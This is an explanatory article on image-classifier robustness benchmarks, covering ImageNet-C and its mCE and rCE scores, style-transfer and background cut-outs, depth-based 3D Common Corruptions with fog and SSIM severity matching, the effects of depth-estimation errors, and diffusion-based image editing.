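# Image robustness benchmarks built from scene geometry and generative models

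## What corruption benchmarks measure and what pixel filters leave out

An image robustness benchmark is a set of test pictures for measuring how well an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, keeps its accuracy when conditions change. Researchers train many classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs covering 1,000 kinds of object, and usually score them on its validation images, which are held back from training. These closely resemble the training photographs, but pictures taken in daily use can be affected by snow, shaking hands or objects in unfamiliar places. Such a change is a nuisance shift if it should leave the correct label alone, as fog does for a picture of a bus.

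### ImageNet-C

The standard test of this kind is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, which gives 75 distorted versions of the set. Three corruptions add noise, and four blur the image. Another four form the weather group of snow, frost, fog and brightness. The last four are contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

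All of these are pixel-space corruptions, meaning that the program computes the distortion from pixel values alone, with no information about the scene. Gaussian noise, the simplest case, adds a random number to every pixel. In the adapted ImageNet-C code that ships with the Python library yamle, the typical size of that number grows from 8% of the brightness range at the lowest severity to 38% at the highest.

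Each distorted picture keeps the label of the original photograph. If the original was labeled "toucan", so are all 75 distorted versions, and a classifier is correct only if it still answers "toucan". The label stays true because the filters leave the object in place, although they may make it very hard to see. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as running from negligible to "pulverizing". They also ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because they want to measure how a classifier handles distortions new to it.

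### Accuracy drop, mCE and rCE

The plainest score is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the unchanged images minus accuracy on the changed ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed two others. Both divide by the result of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others and a raw average would let the hard ones dominate. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is then

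$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The relative corruption error, or rCE, first subtracts the errors that each model already makes on clean images:

$$\mathrm{rCE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

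Researchers multiply both scores by 100, so AlexNet gets 100 on each, and lower is better. The two scores can rank networks differently. The figures below, calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for Gaussian noise, compare AlexNet with ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015.

| Gaussian noise, average of five severities | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
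| Error on noisy images | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy drop | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |
| Corruption error | 100 | 80 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 104 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but it loses more accuracy to the noise because it starts with higher accuracy on clean ones. The same holds across all 15 corruptions, where its mCE is 76.7 and its average rCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had come mostly from better overall accuracy, with hardly any gain in robustness itself. The error on foggy images matters to someone choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour, while the drop in accuracy is more useful to a researcher testing whether a new design resists fog better.

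Clean accuracy does not determine either one. In the same comparison, DenseNet-121 has an error rate of 25.6% on clean images, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but a better mCE of 73.4.

### Where the filters depart from real photographs

Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, because light from a distant object has to cross more droplets on its way to the lens. The fog filter in ImageNet-C adds a random cloud pattern to the picture without regard to distance. The pattern is patchy, so the fog varies across the frame, but on average a dog two metres away and a hill two kilometres behind it receive fog of the same density. *CD-COCO* (2023), a distorted version of the widely used COCO photograph collection, takes its fog from pictures of actual fog. An even layer of it still looked unrealistic, so the builders made it thicker with depth.

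The motion blur filter has a similar fault, because it smears every part of the picture in the same direction and by the same length. When a camera travels sideways during an exposure, near objects sweep across more of the frame than far ones. A fence seen from a train, for example, blurs into streaks while the hills behind it stay sharp. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) gives equal blur at every distance as its example of a corruption unlikely to happen in the real world. This slightly overstates the problem, since a camera that pivots without travelling blurs near and far objects about equally. The filter is therefore a fair model of some hand shake, though it poorly represents the view from a moving car.

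The other filters simplify in the same way. Defocus blur softens the whole frame, even though part of a real scene can be in focus while the rest is blurred. The brightness filter raises every pixel by the same amount and adds no shadows.

Besides imitating some effects poorly, pixel filters cannot make other changes at all. No filter setting will move a dog from a lawn to a beach or turn a wooden chair into a metal one, since that takes a record of which pixels belong to the object and a source of new picture content. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) classes the ImageNet-C corruptions as "low-level", and *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) states that simple corruptions often fail to capture the shifts that occur in the real world. Both papers were presenting a replacement. Their criticism describes the images accurately, but it does not show that better images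 would lead to different conclusions about the classifiers.

### Two early attempts: new textures and new backgrounds

Before diffusion models, researchers tried to change texture and background with simpler tools. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each ImageNet image in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, include AlexNet and ResNet-50.) They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the colours and brushwork of another. A repainted lemur mostly keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur.

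A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of stylized ones. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images instead reached 79.0% on them, so stylized images still contain much of the information needed to identify the object, and most of the drop comes from what the first network learned to rely on.

For a separate experiment, the group made 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Most of the detailed criticism of style transfer concerns this smaller set, which was made with a different transfer method, so it applies only partly to Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive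 Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) identifies a problem with the background, since style transfer spreads the texture over the whole frame, while the shape fills only part of it and is often distorted. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the textured background with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture increased as the background grew stronger, which showed that an artefact of the method affected the result.

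Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people which shape and which texture they saw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, participants agreed at 0.73 about the shape and at only 0.29 about the texture. Stylized-ImageNet also gives no control over the background, as Zhang and colleagues note, and better image quality would not change that.

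In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced ImageNet-9, a benchmark for studying image backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, cut out the objects with an automatic outlining algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They covered the original object in each background with repeated strips of the surrounding scenery. They didn't use a neural network to fill the gap because it might have learned to fill a missing piece of a flower with an insect.

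Cutting and pasting objects leaves rough edges and small traces of the old background, so Xiao and colleagues built a control for these artefacts. They put each object on a background from its own class in one set of images and on a background from a random class in another. Both sets contain the same kinds of artefact, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the influence of the background. For classifiers trained on the full ImageNet, that difference was 6 to 14 percentage points.

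One of these classifiers scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. Its accuracy fell 13.9 points when objects were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and only another 6.0 when the class of the background changed. All five ImageNet-trained classifiers in the comparison lost more at the first step than at the second. Some of that first loss may be a real effect of the background, since a background from the right class can still suit the object badly, such as branches behind a penguin. But without the same-class control, a direct comparison of random backgrounds with the original photographs would have also attributed the errors caused by cutting and pasting to the background.

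Later builders objected more to the visible flaws. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *ImageNet-E* that the obvious artefacts leave doubt about whether the evaluation is precise, and Zhang and colleagues complained of deformed and misplaced objects. Cut-outs are still used for a narrower purpose. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places them on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds to test how well a classifier performs with the object alone.

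### Depth maps and diffusion models

Two tools made it possible to go beyond filters and pasting. One is the depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance from the camera instead of a colour. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) explains how two cameras mounted side by side can measure these distances. A near object shifts more between the two views than a far one, and an object's distance equals the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, an object 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and one 50 metres away by 2.

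ImageNet photographs come from single cameras, so a neural network has to predict their depth from cues in the picture. MiDaS, a common choice, gives only relative depth. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which uses MiDaS to add fog to pictures of drones, notes that such estimates have no fixed scale. MiDaS can place a hill behind a dog, for example, but can't give the distance between them in metres. Relative depth is enough to make fog thicken with distance, but not to determine how thick it would be in a real scene of that size.

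A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Li and colleagues describe the process in two halves. In training, the computer takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$ over many steps, so that at step $t$ the picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0. By the end only static is left. A neural network sees the noisy versions and learns to predict the noise in them. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure static, uses the network's prediction to take away a little of the noise, and repeats this until an image has formed.

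A model such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures, and a second network turns the text prompt into numbers that influence the noise prediction at every step. For example, the prompt "a backpack in the wheat field", from Zhang and colleagues, steers the image towards backpacks and wheat. If the picture then goes into a test set, its label is "backpack" because the prompt contained that word, whereas in ImageNet-C the label came from a photograph of a real object.

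### The competing answers

Some benchmarks, such as 3D Common Corruptions by Kar and colleagues, apply geometry-based corruptions, which are distortions that follow the depth or 3D shape of the scene. Others are generated benchmarks, test sets whose images come wholly or partly from a generative model. These use a diffusion model to edit part of a real photograph or to generate the whole picture from a prompt. Still others use scenes rendered from 3D models, or consist of new photographs, as ObjectNet does with household objects.

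Dünkel and colleagues compare most of these sources on realism, how easily they extend to more classes and shifts, and whether severity can vary smoothly. They rate simple filters as lacking only realism, while new photographs are realistic but fail the other two criteria. Rendered scenes are hard to extend because every class needs its own 3D models, and earlier generated images didn't allow severity to vary smoothly. Only their own generated images meet all three criteria, an expected result given that the comparison appears in the paper introducing those images.

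The disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether more realistic images rank classifiers differently than ImageNet-C does. If they don't, the extra work is of little use to anyone who only wants to choose between classifiers. The second is whether generated images still show the labeled object, since a classifier hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't find a backpack in an image that no longer shows one. The third is whether a lower score on any of these sets predicts lower accuracy on real photographs taken under the same conditions, since the score matters in practice only if it does.

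## Corruptions computed from the depth and shape of the scene

3D Common Corruptions uses a program to distort existing images, as ImageNet-C does, but the program also receives the shape of the scene. Kar and colleagues wanted more realistic images, but taking new photographs like those in ObjectNet requires a lot of manual work. Images from a 3D simulator are easier to produce, but results on them may not carry over to real photographs. By contrast, a program that distorts photographs can run on most existing datasets, and researchers can raise the severity as gradually as they like.

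These corruptions are also fast to compute. On one graphics processor, depth-aware defocus blur took 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for the ordinary filter.

### The 20 corruptions and their inputs

Most of the corruptions need only an image and its depth map. Others need a mesh, a 3D model of the scene's surfaces, including those hidden from the camera. The last column shows which corruptions Kar and colleagues carried over to ImageNet-3DCC, the version for testing image classifiers.

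| Group | Corruptions | Input | In ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of field | near focus, far focus | image and depth | both |
| Camera motion | sideways or vertical blur, forward blur | image and depth | both |
| Weather | fog | image and depth | yes |
| Video | average bit rate, constant rate factor, bit error | image and depth | all three |
| Lighting | flash, shadow, multiple lights | mesh | flash only |
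| View changes | field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter | mesh or panorama | none |
| Semantics | occlusion, scale | mesh with labelled objects | none |
| Noise | low light, ISO noise, colour quantization | image only | all three |

The three noise corruptions use no geometry, so they are pixel-space corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Kar and colleagues added them because cameras often produce such noise and ImageNet-C lacks these versions. Low-light noise darkens the picture, then adds the noise a sensor produces when it collects too little light. ISO noise keeps the noise from the light itself fixed and varies the noise from the electronics. Colour quantization stores each colour with fewer bits, so smooth gradients break into bands.

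### Focus, motion, light and viewpoint

For defocus blur, the program sorts the pixels into layers by distance from the camera. It keeps either the nearest or the farthest part of the scene sharp and sets each layer's blur level by its distance from that part. It then blurs the layers separately and combines them into one image, blending them where they meet.

Near focus and far focus can have very different effects on a classifier. In a close-up of a dog, near focus blurs only the garden behind it, while far focus blurs the dog itself. Near focus therefore mostly tests how much the classifier relies on the background, and far focus tests whether it can recognise a blurred dog.

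To simulate motion blur, the program uses the depth map to place every pixel at its proper distance, which turns the picture into a cloud of coloured points. It then moves a virtual camera along a short path, renders the view from several positions and combines the views into one blurred image. When the camera moves sideways, the length of a point's smear in pixels is the focal length in pixels times the camera's movement, divided by the point's distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 2 centimetres, a chair 2 metres away smears across 10 pixels and a wall 8 metres away across 2.5. When the camera moves forward, the streaks spread outward from the centre of the picture and are again longer for near objects.

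As the camera moves, the chair in this example shifts 7.5 pixels further than the wall and uncovers a strip of wall that the original photograph didn't show. The program fills such gaps by inpainting, which generates plausible content from the surroundings. A few pixels of each blurred image are therefore invented, but they lie beside the object and the blur smears them.

The video corruptions use the same virtual camera. The program makes a short clip from a single photograph, compresses it with H.265, a common video format, and keeps one frame. Two of the three corruptions lower the compression quality, one by limiting the average amount of data per second and the other by limiting the quality setting. The third damages some of the data, as a bad connection would. Geometry supplies only the motion in the clip, while the visible damage comes from the compression or transmission.

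For lighting, Kar and colleagues load the mesh into Blender, a free 3D graphics program, add lamps and render the new illumination. A flash is a lamp at the camera's position. For shadows, the lamp is outside the camera's view, so objects cast shadows across the scene. The third version uses several lamps with random positions and strengths.

Blender also produces the view changes, by rendering the scene again after the camera tilts, rolls or zooms. View jitter moves the camera slightly, to test whether a network's answer changes between almost identical views. To test occlusion, the program selects an object, such as a fridge, and looks for camera positions from which something else, such as a plant, partly hides it. This is more natural than the usual test of deleting random patches of the picture, and the program can calculate from the mesh exactly how much of the fridge is hidden. To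 test scale, the program renders the object from different distances.

### Fog in numbers

The fog corruption uses a standard optical model. For each pixel $x$,

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R$ is the brightness in the clear picture and $I$ is the brightness in the foggy one. $A$ is the brightness of the fog, which scatters daylight towards the camera. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog, and it shrinks as the distance $d$ to the object grows. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog.

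For example, a dark surface with $R = 0.2$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might be in fog with $A = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$ per metre.

| Distance | Share of light that gets through | Brightness in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 20 m | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 50 m | 0.08 | 0.75 |

At 50 metres the surface is almost as bright as the fog. Contrast fades at the same rate as the light, because the difference in brightness between two surfaces at the same distance is also multiplied by $t$. If one has a brightness of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.31 at 5 metres and to 0.03 at 50. A classifier could still recognise a dog's face at 5 metres, but would have very little contrast to use at 50.

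The equation had been used for driving scenes for years. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used it to add fog to street photographs from the Cityscapes collection, creating Foggy Cityscapes. They also linked $\beta$ to visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through. Solving $e^{-\beta d} = 0.05$ gives $d = 2.996/\beta$, so the fog in the example has a visibility of 60 metres. Fog, by definition, cuts visibility to less than a kilometre, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.003 per metre.

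The model assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog can be patchy. It also assumes that the fog has the same brightness across the scene, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally valid only in daylight. At night, street lamps and headlights brighten some parts of the fog far more than others.

A smaller problem concerns the distance $d$. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* that driving datasets usually record depth straight ahead of the camera, while light from the side of the picture travels a longer, slanted path. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the path to a point 500 pixels from the centre is 12% longer than its depth. At 50 metres, this changes the brightness in the example by only about 0.01.

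The Cityscapes depth maps come from two cameras and contain many holes and false values. These errors would damage the simulated fog, so Sakaridis and colleagues repaired the maps first. They discarded depth values where the two cameras recorded different colours for the same point, then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour. Where a patch had enough good values, they fitted a flat surface to it. They gave every other patch the surface of a reliable patch that was nearby and similar in colour. Finally, they used the photograph as a guide to smooth the transmission values without blurring the edges of objects.

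The repair didn't remove every fault. *SynFog* (2024) cites Foggy Cityscapes as an example of synthetic fog with holes and sudden breaks caused by inaccurate outdoor depth. A follow-up, *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), also used the labelled outlines of cars, buildings and other objects to keep the fog cleaner at the edges between near and far things. This method only works on datasets with such outlines, and ImageNet doesn't have them for every picture.

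Hahner and colleagues avoided having to repair depth maps by adding fog to 25,000 rendered street scenes with exact depth data. They took networks that label every pixel in an image, trained them further on either this set or Foggy Cityscapes, and tested them on real photographs of foggy roads. The rendered set gave better results, even when cut to 498 images to match the number of carefully selected Foggy Cityscapes images, and they attributed this to its better fog. The equal numbers rule out quantity as the explanation, but the two sets also show different streets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the depth maps. Even with perfect depth, the program produced bluish fog in some scenes with a cloudless sky because it took the fog's colour from a blue pixel.

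Researchers mainly used these driving datasets to train networks for a single kind of weather. Kar and colleagues included the same fog model in a benchmark with many other corruptions, which raised the problem of how to compare their severities.

### Matching severities with SSIM

A depth-based corruption at severity level 3 is comparable with its ImageNet-C counterpart only if it changes the picture about as much as the filter does. Kar and colleagues measured the change with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, a score that Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004 to compare two versions of an image. For a small window $x$ in the clean picture and the same window $y$ in the distorted one, it is

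$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its brightness, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is large when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The program averages the result over the whole picture. Identical pictures score 1, and the score falls as brightness, contrast or pattern changes.

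Some corruptions, such as motion blur, have a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C. For these, Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength at each of the five levels until the average SSIM over all images equalled that of the ImageNet-C version. For the rest, they chose settings that grew steadily stronger and stayed in a similar SSIM range.

The matching equalises the average visible change but doesn't control where in the picture the change falls. In the fog example, suppose half of a picture shows a dog at 5 metres and the other half a hedge at 50, both with an average brightness of 0.2. Ignoring the small constants, depth-based fog gives the dog an SSIM of 0.86 and the hedge 0.08, for an average of 0.47. An even layer of fog reaches the same average if it lets 43% of the light through everywhere. The two pictures count as equally severe, but the dog keeps 78% of its contrast in the depth-based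 fog and only 43% in the even fog.

Depth-based fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so it is the easier test when the labelled object is close to the camera, such as a dog, and the harder one when the object is far away, such as a ship on the horizon. A difference in accuracy between matched versions of the fog can therefore come from the object's position as well as from the fog's realism.

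Equal SSIM doesn't mean equal difficulty for a network, because the score doesn't account for which details the network uses. It also doesn't measure how often each level occurs in practice. Level 3 motion blur differs from the original image about as much as the level 3 filter version does, but it isn't a typical shaky photograph.

### Results on indoor scenes

Kar and colleagues applied 14 of the corruptions, at five levels each, to 16,000 test images from Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor pictures with scanned 3D geometry. This produced about 1.1 million images. For the other six corruptions, which change the scene itself through view changes, occlusion and scale, they rendered 32,000 views of Replica, a set of detailed 3D models of indoor spaces.

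In the main tests on these images, networks had to estimate the depth of each pixel or its surface normal (the direction the surface faces there) rather than classify the image. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted map and the true one. Kar and colleagues tried several training methods meant to improve robustness, including training on stylized images and on ImageNet-C corruptions. All reduced the error on corrupted images compared with ordinary training, but none came close to the error of an ordinarily trained network on clean images.

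The figures below are errors in surface normals, multiplied by 100. UNet is a convolutional network, and DPT is a transformer, a newer type of network. Omnidata is a larger and more varied training dataset than Taskonomy.

| Network and training data | Error with ImageNet-C's filters | Error with 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| UNet, Taskonomy | 8.15 | 7.08 |
| DPT, Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 |
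| DPT, Omnidata | 6.43 | 6.13 |
| DPT, Omnidata, then ImageNet-C corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Extra training on ImageNet-C's corruptions cut the error on those corruptions by 10%, but the error on 3D Common Corruptions by only 3%. Some gap was to be expected, since the network had been trained on the corruptions in one of the two tests, but a developer who looked only at the first column would have overestimated how much the training helps with other corruptions. More varied training data cut the two errors by 14% and 11%.

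The first three networks had lower errors on the 3D corruptions than on the filters, so greater realism doesn't automatically make a test harder. But the two columns cover different lists of corruptions, and only some have matched severities.

Kar and colleagues also checked whether the new corruptions duplicate the old ones. For each pair of corruptions, they calculated how strongly the changes in the network's predictions were correlated across images. The average was 0.32 between two ImageNet-C corruptions, 0.28 between two of the new ones and 0.30 between one of each. They concluded that the new set is more diverse and overlaps little with the old. The low correlations support the second point, although by this measure the new corruptions overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions about as much as those overlap with each other. The small differences between the averages are weak evidence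 that the new set is more diverse.

Kar and colleagues tested occlusion by measuring how well two networks outlined objects as other things hid more and more of them. The network trained on Omnidata outlined fridges about equally well until half of the fridge was hidden, while its results for couches worsened steadily from the start. The researchers suggest that shape and surroundings may explain the difference. A robot's designer could use such results to identify which objects need another camera angle, but they require a 3D model of the room and can't be produced with a filter.

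### ImageNet-3DCC and predicted depth

Kar and colleagues released ImageNet-3DCC in May 2022. It applies 12 of the corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severity levels, producing 60 distorted versions of the set, compared with 75 in ImageNet-C. The score is again the mCE.

Despite the benchmark's name, only six of its 12 corruptions depend mainly on the shape of the scene: the two focus blurs, the two motion blurs, fog and flash. Three others are noise types that use no depth, and the remaining three are video artefacts in which depth matters little. The mCE weights all 12 equally, so half of the score comes from distortions that have little to do with geometry. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't balance the types of corruption and suggest weighting them in future. The separate results for blur and fog are a better guide to how a classifier copes with realistic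 versions of those corruptions.

View changes, occlusion and scale are missing because they need a mesh, which ImageNet photographs don't come with. Two of the three lighting corruptions are missing too. The third, flash, can work without a mesh because a lamp at the camera casts shadows behind the objects, where the camera can't see them, so the visible surfaces are enough to estimate the effect. A lamp off to one side can cast shadows from things outside the photograph, and the depth map doesn't include those things.

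For the depth maps themselves, Kar and colleagues used MiDaS, which gives relative depth and not metric depth, or distances in metres. More exactly, as *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) explains, the network predicts inverse depth up to an unknown scale and shift. If $d$ is the true distance, the output is

$$p = \frac{a}{d} + b$$

and nobody knows $a$ or $b$ for a given photograph. There was a good reason for this design. Training data for depth come from many sources, including 3D films, and *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) describes how ignoring scale and shift allowed the developers to combine them. A network that has seen such varied material copes better with unfamiliar pictures. *Survey on Monocular Metric Depth Estimation* (2025) calls this a trade of metric precision for generalization.

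For fog, the unknown scale matters little. If every estimated distance is twice the true one, the effect is the same as doubling $\beta$, and the SSIM matching doesn't depend on physical units in any case.

The unknown shift causes a different error because it changes the ratios between distances. Objects at 5 and 50 metres have inverse depths of 0.2 and 0.02. Adding 0.02 turns these into 0.22 and 0.04, or distances of 4.5 and 25 metres. The far object now appears 5.5 times as far away as the near one, instead of ten times. In the earlier fog, the far object's brightness would be 0.63 instead of 0.75, while the near object would hardly change. Small errors in inverse depth therefore mainly affect the background.

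To test whether predicted depth is good enough, Kar and colleagues returned to Replica, where the true depth is known. They made 1,280 corrupted images using the true depth, then made them again using depth predicted by MiDaS, which had not been trained on Replica. They ran their ordinary network on both versions and found a correlation of 0.79 between its errors on the two, across three types of corruption. They concluded that predicted depth is an effective substitute for true depth.

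This supports using MiDaS for comparisons, with some reservations. A correlation of 0.79 means that one set of errors accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other, so individual images can still differ a good deal. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so it could be just as high if MiDaS made every image slightly harder. Some of the correlation may come from the images themselves, since a cluttered room is difficult whichever depth map the program uses, so control comparisons like those in the paper's supplement are important. Replica also contains only indoor scenes, where distances rarely exceed a few metres, so the test doesn't cover the skies and distant hills in many ImageNet photographs.

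### Errors at the edges of objects

A depth map that is accurate on average can still be wrong along the outline of an object, where pixels often cover part of the object and part of the background. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (2026) explains that most networks must assign a single distance to each pixel, so at these boundaries they can predict a distance between that of the object and that of the background. This creates a "flying point" in the empty space between them.

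In the fog example, suppose a dog stands 5 metres away, in front of a hedge 50 metres away. With correct depth, a dark patch of the dog has a brightness of 0.33, and an equally dark patch of hedge has a brightness of 0.75. If the network places the pixels along the dog's edge at 20 metres, they get a brightness of 0.58 and form a pale rim around the dog. This rim might cause a classifier to mislabel the image, and the benchmark would record the mistake as a weakness against fog. In motion blur, the same pixels would move too fast for the hedge and too slowly for the dog.

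*Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026) measured depth errors at edges in recent networks. MoGe-2-L's predicted depth was off by 7.5% on average at edges and 3.7% elsewhere. Depth Anything 3 Metric-L was off by 10.3% and 5.9%, and about a sixth of its edge pixels were flying points. Edges made up only 1.7% of the pixels scored, so these errors hardly affect the usual average. However, they affect fog and blur along an object's outline, which a classifier can use to recognise the object.

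*RealOOB* (2026) tested six depth networks on real photographs with carefully marked object boundaries. The best strict score was 0.260, where 1 means every predicted edge pixel is correct and no true one is missing. This score counts an edge that is one pixel off as a complete miss, so it makes the errors sound larger than they are. The average distance between predicted and true edges ranged from about 2 to 6 pixels, depending on the network. Errors of this size could produce a visible rim in a large photograph, though the rim would shrink when the picture is scaled down to the 224 by 224 pixels that many ImageNet classifiers use.

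### What newer depth estimators change

Kar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the quality of their corruptions was limited by the 3D data used to make them, and that better depth networks should improve the corruptions. The largest change since then has been networks that predict distances in metres from a single photograph. With these, a researcher can set fog to a visibility of 60 metres and get roughly that.

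Early networks that estimated depth in metres were unreliable outdoors. *Depth Pro* (2024) compared several on nuScenes, a collection of street scenes, by measuring their error as a percentage of the true distance. The average error was 14% for UniDepth, 20% for Metric3D v2 and 61% for Depth Anything v2. The choice of network mattered much more than the switch to metres. UniDepth was already accurate enough for fog, since an error of 14% at 50 metres changes the brightness in the example by about 0.02.

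*Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, November 2026) presents a network from Apple that combines metric depth with sharp edges and works on both photographs and video. The paper reports that the network outperforms earlier methods in accuracy, sharpness and consistency between frames. Consistency is of little use for corrupting single photographs, but sharper edges should reduce the pale rims. This is worth checking directly, because *RealOOB* found that sharp-looking depth maps can still have edges in the wrong place.

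None of this changes ImageNet-3DCC, because it is a fixed set of images made with MiDaS depth. A new version with better depth maps would be a different test, and its scores would not be directly comparable with older ones. Better depth also wouldn't be enough to add the missing corruptions, because even a depth map in metres records only the surfaces visible from one position. Occlusion by another object, large changes of viewpoint and shadows from outside the frame would still need further information. A useful experiment would be to remake the fog and blur images with a 2026 network and measure how much the same classifiers' scores change. If they barely changed, the 2022 set would be good enough for ranking models.

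### The RobustBench leaderboard

The best-known public record of results is RobustBench, a website and software package that collects robust models and tests them under the same rules. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to its ImageNet corruption leaderboard in May 2022. They said the corruptions are more realistic and can reveal whether existing models have become too closely adapted to ImageNet-C. The new images could reveal this even if they were no more realistic, because any unfamiliar set of corruptions can show that a model has only learned to handle the familiar ones.

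The leaderboard has gained few entries since. As of May 2026, the table in the software package listed 12 classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier, and the website had a few more. A DeiT-B, an image transformer from a 2022 paper, ranked first, with 81.4% accuracy on clean images and 67.6% on corrupted ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.7% and 39.5%. Croce and colleagues still sort the entries by ImageNet-C, and the package table gives no separate figure for ImageNet-3DCC, so the top entry isn't necessarily the best on the geometry-based corruptions. To find out which model is best from the package, a user has to download the images and run the supplied script, which tests 5,000 images for each corruption at each level.

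Researchers still use the benchmark outside the leaderboard. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies 3D Common Corruptions at level 3 to COCO photographs to test object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report ImageNet-3DCC results for a range of classifiers. The mCE is 73.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 62.3 for the same network trained with a modern recipe, and 53.1 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network.

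On ImageNet-C, the same three networks score 76.7, 66.5 and 53.6. Each score measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's on the same set, so ResNet-50's 73.2 on ImageNet-3DCC means that it makes about 27% fewer errors there than AlexNet does. The lower scores on ImageNet-3DCC therefore don't show that its images are easier. Comparing the difficulty of the two sets would require the plain error rates.

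## Editing real photographs with diffusion models

A diffusion model can change the setting in an existing photograph, for example by replacing the lawn under a dog with a beach, whereas depth-based corruptions can add fog but leave the lawn in place. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023) made an early benchmark of this kind by editing ImageNet images according to text prompts. They expected the diffusion model to preserve the main content of each image, so that the edited image could keep its original label.

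The best argument for editing is that each edited image can be compared with its original. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog sled behind a team of huskies but fails once an edit turns the huskies into schnauzers. If nothing else in the picture changed, the breed of dog caused the mistake. New photographs can't show the cause of a mistake so directly. As Li and colleagues point out, ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in more than the position of the object, so it is hard to tell which difference made a classifier fail.

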